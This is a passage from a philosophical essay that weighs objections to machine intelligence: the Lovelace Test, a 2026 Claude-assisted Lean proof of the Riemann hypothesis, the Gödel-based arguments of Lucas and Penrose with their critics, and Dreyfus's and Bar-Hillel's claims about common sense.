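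The inductive argument is that no machine can do this because none ever has. Someone reasoning the same way in 1953 would have concluded that no human could run a mile in under four minutes, which Roger Bannister did the next year. A weaker version, that a long record of failure makes success less likely, is sensible when the cases in the record are much alike. That condition holds for runners but not for computers, which change greatly from one decade to the next.

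Turing answered some items individually. He granted that someone might make a machine enjoy strawberries and cream, but thought it would be idiotic to try. To the claim that machines cannot make mistakes, he replied that there are two kinds. An idealised machine never malfunctions, by definition, but it can still type a false statement, and a machine that draws conclusions from limited evidence must sometimes do so. As for being the subject of its own thought, a machine could help to write its own programs, which he expected in the near future. (Turing treated the argument from Gödel's theorem separately, replying that nobody had proved humans free of the limits it sets for machines.)

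### The Lovelace Test

In 2001 three American researchers, Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci, turned Lovelace's objection into a test. They thought that a program could pass Turing's conversation test by trickery, and they wanted one that only a machine that originates something could pass. A machine passes the Lovelace Test if it meets three conditions:

- It produces some output, such as a story.
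- The output comes from a process the machine can repeat, not from a chance hardware fault.
- The machine's designers, or anyone with their knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output from its architecture, its stored knowledge and its basic functions.

Bringsjord and Ferrucci wrote a program called BRUTUS that produced short stories about betrayal. BRUTUS failed the Lovelace Test because they could explain how it produced them.

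Humans have no designers, so the nearest substitute is a scientist who knows everything currently known about the brain. Such a scientist cannot explain how the composer arrived at her melody, so the composer passes, but only because neuroscience is incomplete. If scientists later traced the melody from her memories through her nerve cells to her hand, she would fail, although the melody and the way she wrote it would be the same. A defender can reply that no such explanation will ever exist for real creativity, but this assumes a difference between humans and machines.

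Trained networks, by contrast, pass too easily. Engineers usually cannot say how a network produced a particular output, whether it is a good poem, a clumsy sentence or a wrong date, so a network could pass with output that nobody would call original. Turing had foreseen such machines. He wanted to allow a machine whose constructors could not satisfactorily describe how it worked because they had built it largely by experiment.

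Whether an LLM passes depends on what counts as an explanation, but neither a loose standard nor a strict one separates people from trained networks. An LLM's designers can say that training on a great deal of text strengthened whatever connections led to good predictions. If that is enough, every LLM fails, but so does the composer, whom a biologist can explain just as loosely by evolution and music lessons. If the explanation has to account for a particular melody or sentence step by step, both the composer and the LLM pass for now.

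### New mathematics in 2026

Lovelace's most specific claim was that the engine could not anticipate mathematical truths. Mathematics is a good place to look for originality, because people can check whether a result is true and whether anyone knew it before.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough values of *s* is the sum

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots$$

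and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains, Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the function's zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line, where the real part of *s* is 1/2. This gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

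On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's LLM. He published it only in Lean, a language for writing proofs in such detail that a computer can check every step. The proof has about 17 million lines.

The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified Alpöge's proof the next day on four grounds. First, the formal statement of the hypothesis matches what mathematicians mean by it. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, and experts had vetted it. Second, dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Third, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was identical to Mathlib's statement. Fourth, several checking programs written in different programming languages accepted the proof, so a bug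 in Lean is very unlikely to have let a mistake through.

Individual mathematicians ran their own checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof adds no unproved assumptions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found the same and also ran a second, independently written checker on the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend. Both used Claude to help run the checks, but the programs that accepted the proof are ordinary software that applies fixed rules.

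*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps. The first, which is the hard one, sets an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers. The limit holds throughout some stretches of the number line, and such stretches occur arbitrarily far out. The second step shows that a zero of the zeta function to the right of Riemann's line would break the limit. The third uses a symmetry of the function, by which a zero to the left of the line would imply one to the right, so all the zeros must be on the line.

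#### What the human did

Alpöge contributed a good deal. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement at length. In it, Alpöge wrote that he had started the two of them on combining two different ideas from a simplified problem, and had guided the work to the right setting for using them on the real one. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". As an example, he said that Claude had proposed handling a sum over numbers up to *X* with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. The chain had length √*X*, which Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

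Giving Alpöge all the credit, as someone who holds the strong reading might, doesn't fit Lovelace's account of the engine. Her account requires that people know the series of operations to go through, and nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge could suggest a direction, as a doctoral supervisor does, but he couldn't write out the steps. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, has not settled how to treat the case. Its president said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

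Another argument is that Claude originated nothing because it only recombined what mathematicians had written, but this would also deny Andrew Wiles any originality. The proof does rely heavily on earlier work. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that it draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Human proofs rely on earlier work too. Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s by way of a conjecture about elliptic curves that other people had proposed, and Kenneth Ribet had already shown that the theorem would follow from it.

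The proof also surprised people. Mowshowitz notes that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035, though many of them had not updated their predictions recently. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) compares the proof to Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which commentators at first took for a mistake. The surprise at the proof is better evidence than Turing's surprises about voltages. He could have avoided those by calculating more carefully, but mathematicians had been working on the hypothesis for 167 years.

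The result also shows why a lack of explanation is a poor test of originality. No human has read the whole proof, and McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has begun a readable guide, but its 265-page draft leaves thirteen hypotheses unproved. If he finishes it, mathematicians will understand the proof much better, but the ideas in the proof will be no less new than they were in November.

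#### Results with less human guidance

Other results from 2026 are harder to credit to a human guide. Torres notes that in October, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of which its model had produced from a single prompt. The people involved chose the problems and asked for solutions. Although none of these results is as famous as the Riemann proof, they bear more directly on the strong reading, because a single prompt contains very little of what goes into a proof.

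In August, Anthropic's staff asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Claude failed, but on a related question about the zeros of the zeta function it raised the best known lower bound from 41.6% to 67.2%, which Anthropic called an "unintended byproduct". Claude proposed writing the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. The request started the work, but nobody ordered this result, so it counts against the popular version of Lovelace's claim, that machines can do only what we order them to do.

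The strong reading, then, is false of digital computers as a claim about performance. Someone can still defend it by narrowing "originate" to something like posing a great question, which Riemann did in this case, or by making it a claim about what the machine experiences as it works.

The modest reading fares better, though less well than it may seem. Claude runs on digital computers, so by Turing's argument about universal machines the Analytical Engine could in principle have run it too, given enough storage and an enormous amount of time. Turing estimated that the engine would have been about 100 times slower than the Manchester computer, which he already considered slow. The engine's size, speed and lack of a suitable program kept it from finding new theorems, and Lovelace could not have known in 1843 that such a program was possible.

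## Gödel's theorem and the claim that machines cannot match mathematicians

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas made an argument about every program anyone could ever write, whereas Lovelace could speak only for the programs people knew how to write in 1843. Lucas based his argument on a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931, so it looked more like a proof than anything earlier sceptics had offered.

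### What Gödel proved

Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, which Batzoglou (2021), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem*, describes as a language of symbols, some axioms, and some rules for deriving new lines from old ones. A proof is a list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Checking a proof only requires comparing strings of symbols, so a computer can do it. Batzoglou proves that 1 + 1 = 2 in seven lines of Peano arithmetic, a standard system for whole numbers with addition and multiplication.

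A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every statement in its language, including 0 = 1.

Gödel gave every formula a code number. The claim that a list of formulas proves a given formula then becomes a claim about numbers, which can be written in arithmetic. For any system S with enough arithmetic, he could therefore write a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof in S".

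Suppose that S proves G. The proof is a definite list of lines, and S has enough arithmetic to confirm that the list is a proof, so S also proves that G has a proof in S. But G amounts to the claim that G has no proof in S, so S is inconsistent. Therefore, if S is consistent, it does not prove G, which means that G is true.

G can look like ordinary mathematics. Krajewski (2020) notes in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* that it can take the form of a claim that a particular equation has no whole-number solutions. Writing G down doesn't take genius, because Gödel's method is a recipe that works on any system of this kind.

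The system can even carry out most of this reasoning itself. If ⊢ means "proves" and Con(S) is the statement that S is consistent, then for a consistent S:

$$S\vdash \mathrm{Con}(S)\rightarrow G \quad\text{and}\quad S\nvdash G,\quad\text{so}\quad S\nvdash \mathrm{Con}(S)$$

Gödel's second theorem is that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If S could do so, it could also prove G.

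### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued as follows:

1. A computer has a limited number of built-in assumptions and types of operation. With enough time and paper, someone could write these down as axioms and rules, so the arithmetical statements that the computer can produce as true are the theorems of a formal system.
2. A computer that is a good model of the mind must be able to do arithmetic, and it must be consistent.
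3. So there is a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this sentence is true.
5. So the computer is not a good model of the mind, and neither is any other.

Lucas pointed out that adding the missing sentence to the computer's axioms makes a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. The same is true of adding a rule that generates one Gödel sentence after another. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent presents a machine and he then finds something it cannot do.

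He expected machines to outdo human minds in many respects and called the question they cannot answer "rather niggling, even trivial". He wanted to show that minds and machines differ, not that minds are better. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore would not refute him, and anyone who cites him to show that computers will never be as good at mathematics as people is claiming more than he did.

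Lucas also allowed that a very complicated artefact might one day answer Gödel questions correctly. He said it would then "cease to be a machine", because nobody could work out what it would do from its parts and how they were put together. This definition of a machine protects his claim from some possible counterexamples, but not from programs on digital computers, since the parts of a digital computer determine what it does.

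### Lucas in the machine's place

In the three-line form, the argument is:

1. A computer that does arithmetic works by the rules of a consistent formal system.
2. Nothing that works by the rules of a consistent formal system can prove its own Gödel sentence.
3. So a computer cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.

The argument's general premise is Gödel's theorem, so no human can be a counterexample to it. The test is therefore whether humans have the ability that the computer lacks. Lucas's example is a person who recognises the Gödel sentence of some other system, but a computer can do that too. A program can construct the Gödel sentence of a system S and, if given the assumption that S is consistent, conclude that the sentence is true. To compare humans and computers under the same conditions, one has to ask whether a person can do this for their own Gödel sentence.

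The philosopher C. H. Whiteley asked something close to this a year after Lucas's paper, in *Minds, Machines and Godel: A Reply to Mr Lucas* (1962). He objected to settling whether minds are machines by "a kind of logical conjuring-trick", though he did not defend the view that they are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* gives his example, the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula."

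Suppose Lucas asserts Whiteley's sentence. If it is true, he has done something he cannot do consistently, so he is inconsistent. If he is consistent, he therefore cannot assert it. But then the sentence is true, and everyone else can see that it is. Lucas can't avoid the problem by saying "Whiteley's sentence is true", because that commits him to the same thing. His students can assert the sentence without any trouble, but nobody would conclude that they have a kind of mind he lacks.

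Lucas can fairly answer that Whiteley's sentence isn't arithmetic. It depends on what counts as asserting something, and it resembles old paradoxes such as "This sentence is false." A closer parallel would be a real Gödel sentence for Lucas, but constructing one requires his formal system. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* applies Lucas's own translation to a human being, with the person's physical state at some moment as the axioms and the laws of physics as the rules. If a computer could in principle calculate what those laws imply for a brain, Lucas has a Gödel sentence too.

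Nobody could write out the Gödel sentence for a machine equivalent to Lucas, so nobody knows whether he would recognise it as true. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that people may be machines too complicated to find out which machines they are. Lucas replied that other mathematicians, and computers, could help him find the sentence. But a machine could also have outside help. Chalmers points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a system from using outside resources to learn that it is consistent.

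### Knowing that a system is consistent

Hilary Putnam found a problem in step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true *if* S is consistent, and S can prove this conditional statement itself. To conclude that G is true, a person must also know that S is consistent, which Gödel's proof doesn't show.

For example, Gottlob Frege spent years building a system of logic from axioms he thought were plainly true. In 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. Suppose a follower of Lucas had examined the system in 1900, already knowing Gödel's method. She would have found the axioms convincing and declared the Gödel sentence true. But an inconsistent system proves everything, including its Gödel sentence, so the sentence was false.

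People sometimes cannot tell whether a system's Gödel sentence is true. Krajewski gives the example of NF, a version of set theory that W. V. Quine proposed in 1937. In 2020 nobody knew whether NF was consistent, so nobody could say whether its Gödel sentence was true. Logicians settled the question of consistency only in 2024, with a proof that the software Lean had checked.

Knowing one's own consistency is harder still. If a person is a consistent formal system, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem means she cannot prove her own consistency within that system. Perhaps she can if she isn't a formal system, but Lucas cannot assume that she isn't one, because that is what he set out to show.

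Lucas replied that although people contradict themselves, their contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies", since people try to remove them when they notice them. He also noted that an inconsistent formal system proves everything, including that 0 = 1, which a sane person won't accept. Finally, he argued that people have to assume they are consistent to think at all.

The observation about mistakes is true, but it doesn't show that human beliefs are consistent underneath. Frege worked for years with contradictory axioms without coming to believe that 0 = 1, because he had not yet come across the contradiction. Having to assume something is also different from knowing it, just as a hiker who must cross a frozen lake has to assume that the ice will hold without knowing that it will.

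#### Turing's fallible machines

Turing had answered an earlier version of the argument in 1950. He wrote that people give wrong answers too often to be very pleased when a machine gives one, and that a person who beats one machine has not beaten all of them at once. Lucas was right to reply that these two remarks were beside the point, since he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior.

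But Turing had made a better point in a 1947 lecture, where he said that theorems like Gödel's show that a machine cannot be both infallible and intelligent, but leave open how intelligent a fallible machine can be. A mathematician guesses, makes mistakes and withdraws claims, and a program can do this too. Lucas thought that Gödel's results would still apply to a self-correcting machine, because it would correct itself by rules. Putnam disagreed. In a passage that Krajewski quotes, he wrote that programs that can revise their conclusions about what they have proved "are not of the kind to which Gödel's Theorem applies".

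Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, argues that Gödel's theorem applies to human thinking only if humans are infallible and reason solely by formal rules, and that psychological experiments contradict both assumptions. Near-infallibility is not enough, because a single contradiction would let a formal system prove every statement. Anyone who applies the theorem to a fallible program but not to a fallible person needs to explain the difference.

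#### Why no fixed method can beat every machine

Lucas might say that he needs only a way of answering whichever machine his opponent presents, not general knowledge of consistency. Krajewski proves that any such method that follows a definite rule leads to contradiction.

Number all possible machines, and let F(n) be the sentence that Lucas offers against machine n. The method works if, whenever machine n is consistent, F(n) is a sentence that machine n does not prove. Now collect all of Lucas's answers into a set A. Because F follows a rule, some machine k can list exactly the sentences in A. Suppose that A is consistent. Then machine k is consistent, so F(k) must be a sentence that machine k does not prove:

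$$F(k)\notin A$$

But F(k) is one of Lucas's answers, so it is in A. The supposition was false, and Lucas's answers taken together are inconsistent.

When Lucas follows Gödel's recipe, he will sometimes answer an inconsistent machine with its Gödel sentence, which is false. In later papers he asked his opponents to present only consistent machines. But no program can reliably tell which machines are consistent, so anyone who could always meet his request would already have an ability that no machine has. Lucas could also say that his method follows no rule, which may be true, but he would need another argument to show it.

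### Penrose's two versions

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 in *The Emperor's New Mind*, using Turing's closely related theorem about which computations stop. He considered the possibility that mathematicians follow an algorithm too complicated for them to understand, but objected that "this flies in the face of what mathematics is all about" (quoted in Krajewski). He argued that a proof breaks down into steps that anyone with the right training can see are correct.

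This is a good description of proofs, but it doesn't follow that whatever produces them is equally simple. LLMs, for example, now write proofs in steps small enough for Lean to check, yet nobody can tell from their weights how they found those steps. A brain could work the same way.

Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) argues more cautiously that mathematicians do not use an algorithm that they could know to be sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Chalmers accepts this conclusion but thinks it is compatible with AI. If a person's reasoning is a sound formal system, that system is probably about as complicated as a brain, and there is no reason to expect the person to be able to tell that it is sound by looking at it.

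The 1994 book also contains a new argument, which most reviewers missed. In outline, Penrose reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that the formal system F captures all the mathematics I can prove.
2. I am sound, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F".
3. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove that sentence, although on my supposition F′ captures everything I can now see.
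5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

In the new version, Penrose infers that F is sound from his own soundness, so nobody has to examine F and find it consistent. This gives him an answer to Putnam's objection about complicated machines, but the argument now depends on whether he knows that he himself is sound.

#### Chalmers and Feferman

Chalmers argues that this knowledge causes the contradiction with or without a machine. His argument concerns a reasoner who can do basic arithmetic, draws simple inferences, knows what she believes and is certain that she is consistent. Gödel's method gives a sentence that amounts to "I do not believe this sentence." She sees that believing it would make her inconsistent. Since she is certain that she is consistent, she concludes that she doesn't believe it. But that is what the sentence states, so she now believes it and is inconsistent. The argument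 does not assume that she is a computer. Chalmers concludes that people may be sound but cannot know it with complete certainty.

In his reply, Penrose (1996) limited the argument to statements that a particular computation never stops. Chalmers's sentence needn't be one of these if the reasoner isn't a computer. Penrose described an imaginary reasoner who is right about every such statement and can trust itself, which shows that self-trust is not always contradictory. But he made this reasoner right by definition, and mathematicians have no such guarantee. Even in the limited version, as Krajewski observes, one can escape the contradiction by giving up either the claim that the mind is equivalent to F or the claim to know that F is sound, so logic alone doesn't favour Penrose's choice to give up the first.

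The logician Solomon Feferman also reviewed the book, in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), and listed several technical errors. The most important concerned the sentence Gödel originally used. Penrose accepted the corrections and said, reasonably, that they left his main argument untouched. Still, Penrose, one of the leading mathematicians of his time, had held a false belief about Gödel's theorem through two printings of a book about it.

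### Idealised mathematicians

Both men would answer that they meant an idealised mathematician, who has unlimited time and whose slips get corrected. Penrose held that mathematicians can recognise their mistakes by their own standards, and that only the "unassailable" results left after correction need to be true.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott replied with a case from the history of mathematics. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Percy Heawood found the mistake in 1890. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many competent mathematicians were wrong for eleven years. Mathematicians did correct themselves in the end, as Penrose can say, but a mathematician in 1885 could not have known that Kempe's theorem did not yet belong among the unassailable results, and mathematicians today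 may be in the same position with a theorem that everyone accepts.

There is good evidence that people correct their errors, but no evidence that computers can't. Idealising the human but not the machine also breaks the rule of matched conditions. If the mathematician has unlimited time and a critic like Heawood to find her mistakes, the program should too.

Penrose suggested that humans differ physically from computers because consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells, that no computer could simulate. If he were right, a human could not be translated into a formal system, and humans would be exempt from the limit Gödel proved. But physicists have doubted that such effects could matter in something as warm as a brain, and Chalmers remarks that without the argument from Gödel there is little reason to believe that the physics is uncomputable. Lucas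 and Penrose both exempt humans by assuming that humans differ from machines.

### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel thought his theorem proved less. In a 1951 lecture he concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are certain questions about whether equations have whole-number solutions that no human could ever settle by any proof. Both could be true.

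Gödel believed, for philosophical reasons, that the mind surpasses every machine and that people can in principle solve all such problems, but he did not claim that the theorem established this. In 1972 he told the logician Hao Wang that there might be a theorem-proving machine equivalent to mathematical intuition, and that people might even discover it by experience, but that they could not prove that it was equivalent or that it produced only correct theorems.

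It follows, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz shows, that if the mind is a machine, it cannot consistently believe that its own mathematical beliefs are consistent. He calls this result "highly counterintuitive", but it limits what people could know about themselves and doesn't give them an ability that computers lack.

Gödel proved that no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can prove every arithmetical truth, and this limit will apply to any future computer. Lucas's claim that machines cannot match mathematicians also assumes that human mathematicians are free of this limit, which Gödel did not prove.

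### Blind spots in language models

*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (Buono, 2026), a draft from September, applies the same kind of reasoning to LLMs. Buono argues that every consistent, finite system of symbols and rules that is expressive enough to describe itself has at least one theorem about its own limits that it cannot produce. Buono treats an LLM with fixed weights as an enormous table that gives the most probable next token for each text that fits in the model's memory.

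According to the paper, it is doubtful that LLMs meet the two conditions. A model may contradict itself when users word their prompts differently, and Buono thinks that practical LLMs probably aren't expressive enough by themselves. The paper therefore considers an LLM combined with a proof checker such as Lean. Its conclusion about this pair is right, but follows from Gödel's original theorem alone. If Lean is consistent and the pair accepts only what Lean can prove, the pair will never certify Lean's Gödel sentence, and neither will a human who submits proofs to Lean.

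The draft also wrongly assumes that a computer can always decide whether a system proves a given statement, because the computer can list all the proofs. If a proof exists, the list will eventually include it. If there is none, the search never ends, so it never establishes that the statement has no proof.

Buono infers that "blind spots" will remain however developers retrain the model or redesign the checker. This is true in that each consistent combination of model and checker has some sentence it can't prove, but that sentence can change each time, and the theorem doesn't prevent the new system from proving far more than the old one. The theorem also doesn't imply that any particular question mathematicians care about is out of reach.

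One objection is that humans are finite too and so have the same limit. Buono calls this "correct in its essential spirit" and replies that the paper's aim was never to show that LLMs are worse off than people.

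## Dreyfus and the claim that common sense cannot be programmed

Bar-Hillel and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based their arguments on everyday abilities that they thought programmers could not put into a computer. Everybody has to work out what ambiguous sentences mean, for example, whereas few people ever need to recognise the Gödel sentence of a formal system.

### The encyclopedia problem

Bar-Hillel's example was "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy looking for his toy box, where "pen" means a playpen. Many researchers would have had the program use the surrounding words to choose the meaning. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum did much to start research on machine translation, had suggested that enough words on either side would settle the meaning of any word. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who know things that are not in the text.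 A program that uses the word "inkstand" to select the writing pen will be right about "The pen was in the inkstand" but probably wrong about "The inkstand was in the pen". To get both right, a reader has to know how big inkstands and the two kinds of pen are.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone could give the computer this knowledge. He replied that this would require a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical", because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

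A human memory is finite too, so if reading the story required a store of infinitely many facts, no human could read it. Bar-Hillel avoided this consequence by saying that people infer such facts when they need them. He allowed that a machine might make the same inferences, but wrote that there was "so far no serious proposal" for making it draw them in the same circumstances as a reader would. That may well have been true in 1960, but it supports a claim about the programs of 1960, not about every imaginable program.

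The box example comes from an appendix. In the main report of *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) did not believe that machines would ever translate consistently well unless their programs let them learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word". Good translations by an LLM refute the claim about every imaginable program, but they are compatible with this narrower claim because an LLM learns from text.

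### What Dreyfus saw people doing

Dreyfus came to the subject through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Dreyfus to evaluate its AI research, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon led. In 1957 Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and prove an important new theorem.

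In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus found that work on game playing, problem solving and translation had each had quick early success and then run into unexpected difficulties. Pattern recognition had not had even the early success. He compared the researchers to alchemists, who got mercury out of what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold.

Dreyfus thought the difficulties arose because programs dealt with possibilities one by one, which people mostly avoid having to do. One chess player whom Newell and Simon recorded said, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and only then began to work through possible moves. Newell and Simon estimated that a player considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move, so this one could hardly have found the undefended rook by checking everything. Dreyfus thought the rest of the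 board stays at the edge of the player's attention and makes some areas look promising or dangerous. People are similarly aware of a ticking clock, which they notice only when it stops.

Dreyfus also argued that people can tell what is essential to a problem. Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw had written a program that planned its solutions to logic problems by ignoring inessential steps. But before the program started, the programmers themselves had classified eight of the twelve permitted operations as essential and the other four as inessential. Dreyfus thought this sorting was the part that required insight.

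Finally, people can leave a meaning vague. To a child in a crowd, "Stand near me" means press close, but a scientist at a bomb test might say it to a colleague a mile away. The listener makes the phrase only as exact as the occasion requires.

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, attributed four assumptions to AI researchers:

- The biological assumption is that the brain works like a digital computer, with nerve cells as its switches.
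- The psychological assumption is that the mind works by applying rules to pieces of information, as a program does.
- The epistemological assumption is that explicit rules can capture whatever people know how to do, even if people don't follow those rules themselves.
- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate facts, each of which makes sense without the others, so that someone could list them for a computer.

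Dreyfus rejected the biological assumption on physiological evidence. Nerve cells seem to carry information in their firing rate, which can vary continuously, even though firing itself looks digital because a cell either fires or does not.

His alternative gave the body a large role. Following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus held that things matter to people and belong together from the start, so people do not first take in bare facts and then work out what they mean. When a hungry woman walks into a kitchen, her needs and her practised ways of moving already make some things stand out, without her listing shapes and calculating which of them are food. Dreyfus's claim was only about digital computers. He had no objection to an artificial creature with a body, provided that its parts were enough like human ones.

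### Rules for applying rules

Suppose a restaurant gives a robot waiter the rule "Clear the plate when the guest has finished." The robot needs a test for this, so the restaurant adds a rule that a guest has finished when the knife and fork lie side by side. But some guests put them down like that to answer the phone, so the robot needs another rule for those guests, and that rule will have exceptions too. Ludwig Wittgenstein had discussed the general problem that if applying a rule always takes another rule, nobody can ever apply any rule.

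The version in Dreyfus's 1965 paper is about planning. A program that picks out the facts relevant to a problem needs a second program to tell it what counts as relevant, and the second needs a third, unless a programmer steps in and decides. In the three-line form, the argument is:

1. A digital computer does everything by following rules.
2. Nothing that does everything by following rules can have common sense, because it would need endless further rules to apply them.
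3. So a digital computer cannot have common sense.

A human waiter who worked only by rules would also never clear the plates. Waiters do clear plates, so Dreyfus concluded that they do not work only by rules. Because this conclusion exempts humans from his argument, the next questions are what evidence there is that humans differ from machines in this way and whether common sense depends on the difference.

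Some of the evidence comes from people's own experience, such as the chess player's report, but the player may have followed rules without being aware of it. Dreyfus answered that if players could search thousands of positions unconsciously, it would be odd for them to switch to slow, conscious counting just when they had found something interesting. That argument is reasonable, though not a proof. Programmers' trouble writing rules for translation also suggests that people translate in some other way.

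Dreyfus's explanation of why the psychological assumption is wrong shows a problem with extending the argument to all computers. He wrote that a scientist can describe the brain with equations, but that this doesn't mean the brain is solving them, just as planets don't solve equations to stay in their orbits. He was right about the planets, but an astronomer's computer does solve the equations, and it correctly predicts where Mars will be. A computer can therefore get the right answer by following rules even if the thing it imitates follows none.

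The regress also has to stop somewhere in a computer, and it stops at the circuits. They carry out the instruction "add" without a further rule for how to apply it. Dreyfus himself noted that the rules are built into the circuits and need no interpreter. These rules are about digits. Symbolic AI added handwritten rules about plates, and the handwritten rules are the ones with endless exceptions. The programmers of a neural network write no rules about plates. They train it on many examples of finished and unfinished meals, and the computer's own rules cover only how to multiply and add.

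Dreyfus did not consider training a network as a route for machines. In 1965 he discussed programs with handwritten rules and the possibility of calculating the physics of a whole brain. He accepted the second in principle but thought it hopeless in practice, because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. Training a network requires neither handwritten rules nor a physical simulation of the brain. He came close to the idea in 1972, when he wrote that if the brain were a network of randomly connected nerve cells, there might be no series of rule-governed steps that described its activity. He meant this as a point about minds, but it is just as true of a network simulated on a digital computer.

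Dreyfus's argument therefore does not also rule out common sense in humans, because it relies on a difference between humans and machines. Evidence supports that difference for programs made of handwritten rules, but for digital computers in general, Dreyfus only assumed that common sense depends on it.

### The game against Mac Hack

In his 1965 paper, Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", after describing how a ten-year-old novice beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 1960. This was a claim about the programs of the time, and the three programmers had themselves called such programs mediocre. Dreyfus later lost to a chess program, and people often say he had claimed that computers would never play chess, which simplifies what he wrote.

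Dreyfus also made stronger claims. He wrote that because a program has to skip some moves to save time, "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". He then said that for chess this was only a practical objection, since a computer could in principle work through every possible game. He put chess among the activities that programs could handle only to a small extent, and suggested that they might be near the limit of what they could do.

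In 1967 Dreyfus lost badly to Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI there, had arranged the game. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) reports that a newsletter for AI researchers then printed the moves with no comment except Dreyfus's line about amateur chess, and that Dreyfus protested that the line was a statement of fact, not a prediction. Papert asked why Dreyfus had then used it as evidence of what digital computers could never do.

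Both had a point. A program from 1967 cannot refute a claim about the programs of 1965. But Dreyfus had inferred from the weakness of those programs that a limit was near, and Mac Hack showed that their weakness was poor evidence for one. One win over an amateur didn't show that Mac Hack saw the board as people do, or that a program would ever beat a master.

Simon's prediction did worse than Dreyfus's statement. The ten years ended in 1967, and no computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus was right that people play chess differently, but a computer could win without playing as people do.

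### Papert's reply

In his draft paper, Papert applied his own version of human substitution to Dreyfus's example of betting on horses. Dreyfus had written that, besides a horse's age and form, it may matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. He argued that a computer that examined every such fact would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert replied that any person who is not superhumanly quick and well informed will also sometimes do worse than another human. He called Dreyfus's mistake the "superhuman human fallacy". Dreyfus's argument proves that human gamblers, like computers, will lose some bets.

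Papert also answered an argument about context. Dreyfus had said that each word in a sentence gets its meaning partly from the others, so a computer, which needs definite data, would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert compared this to the equations

$$x+y=101,\qquad x-y=99$$

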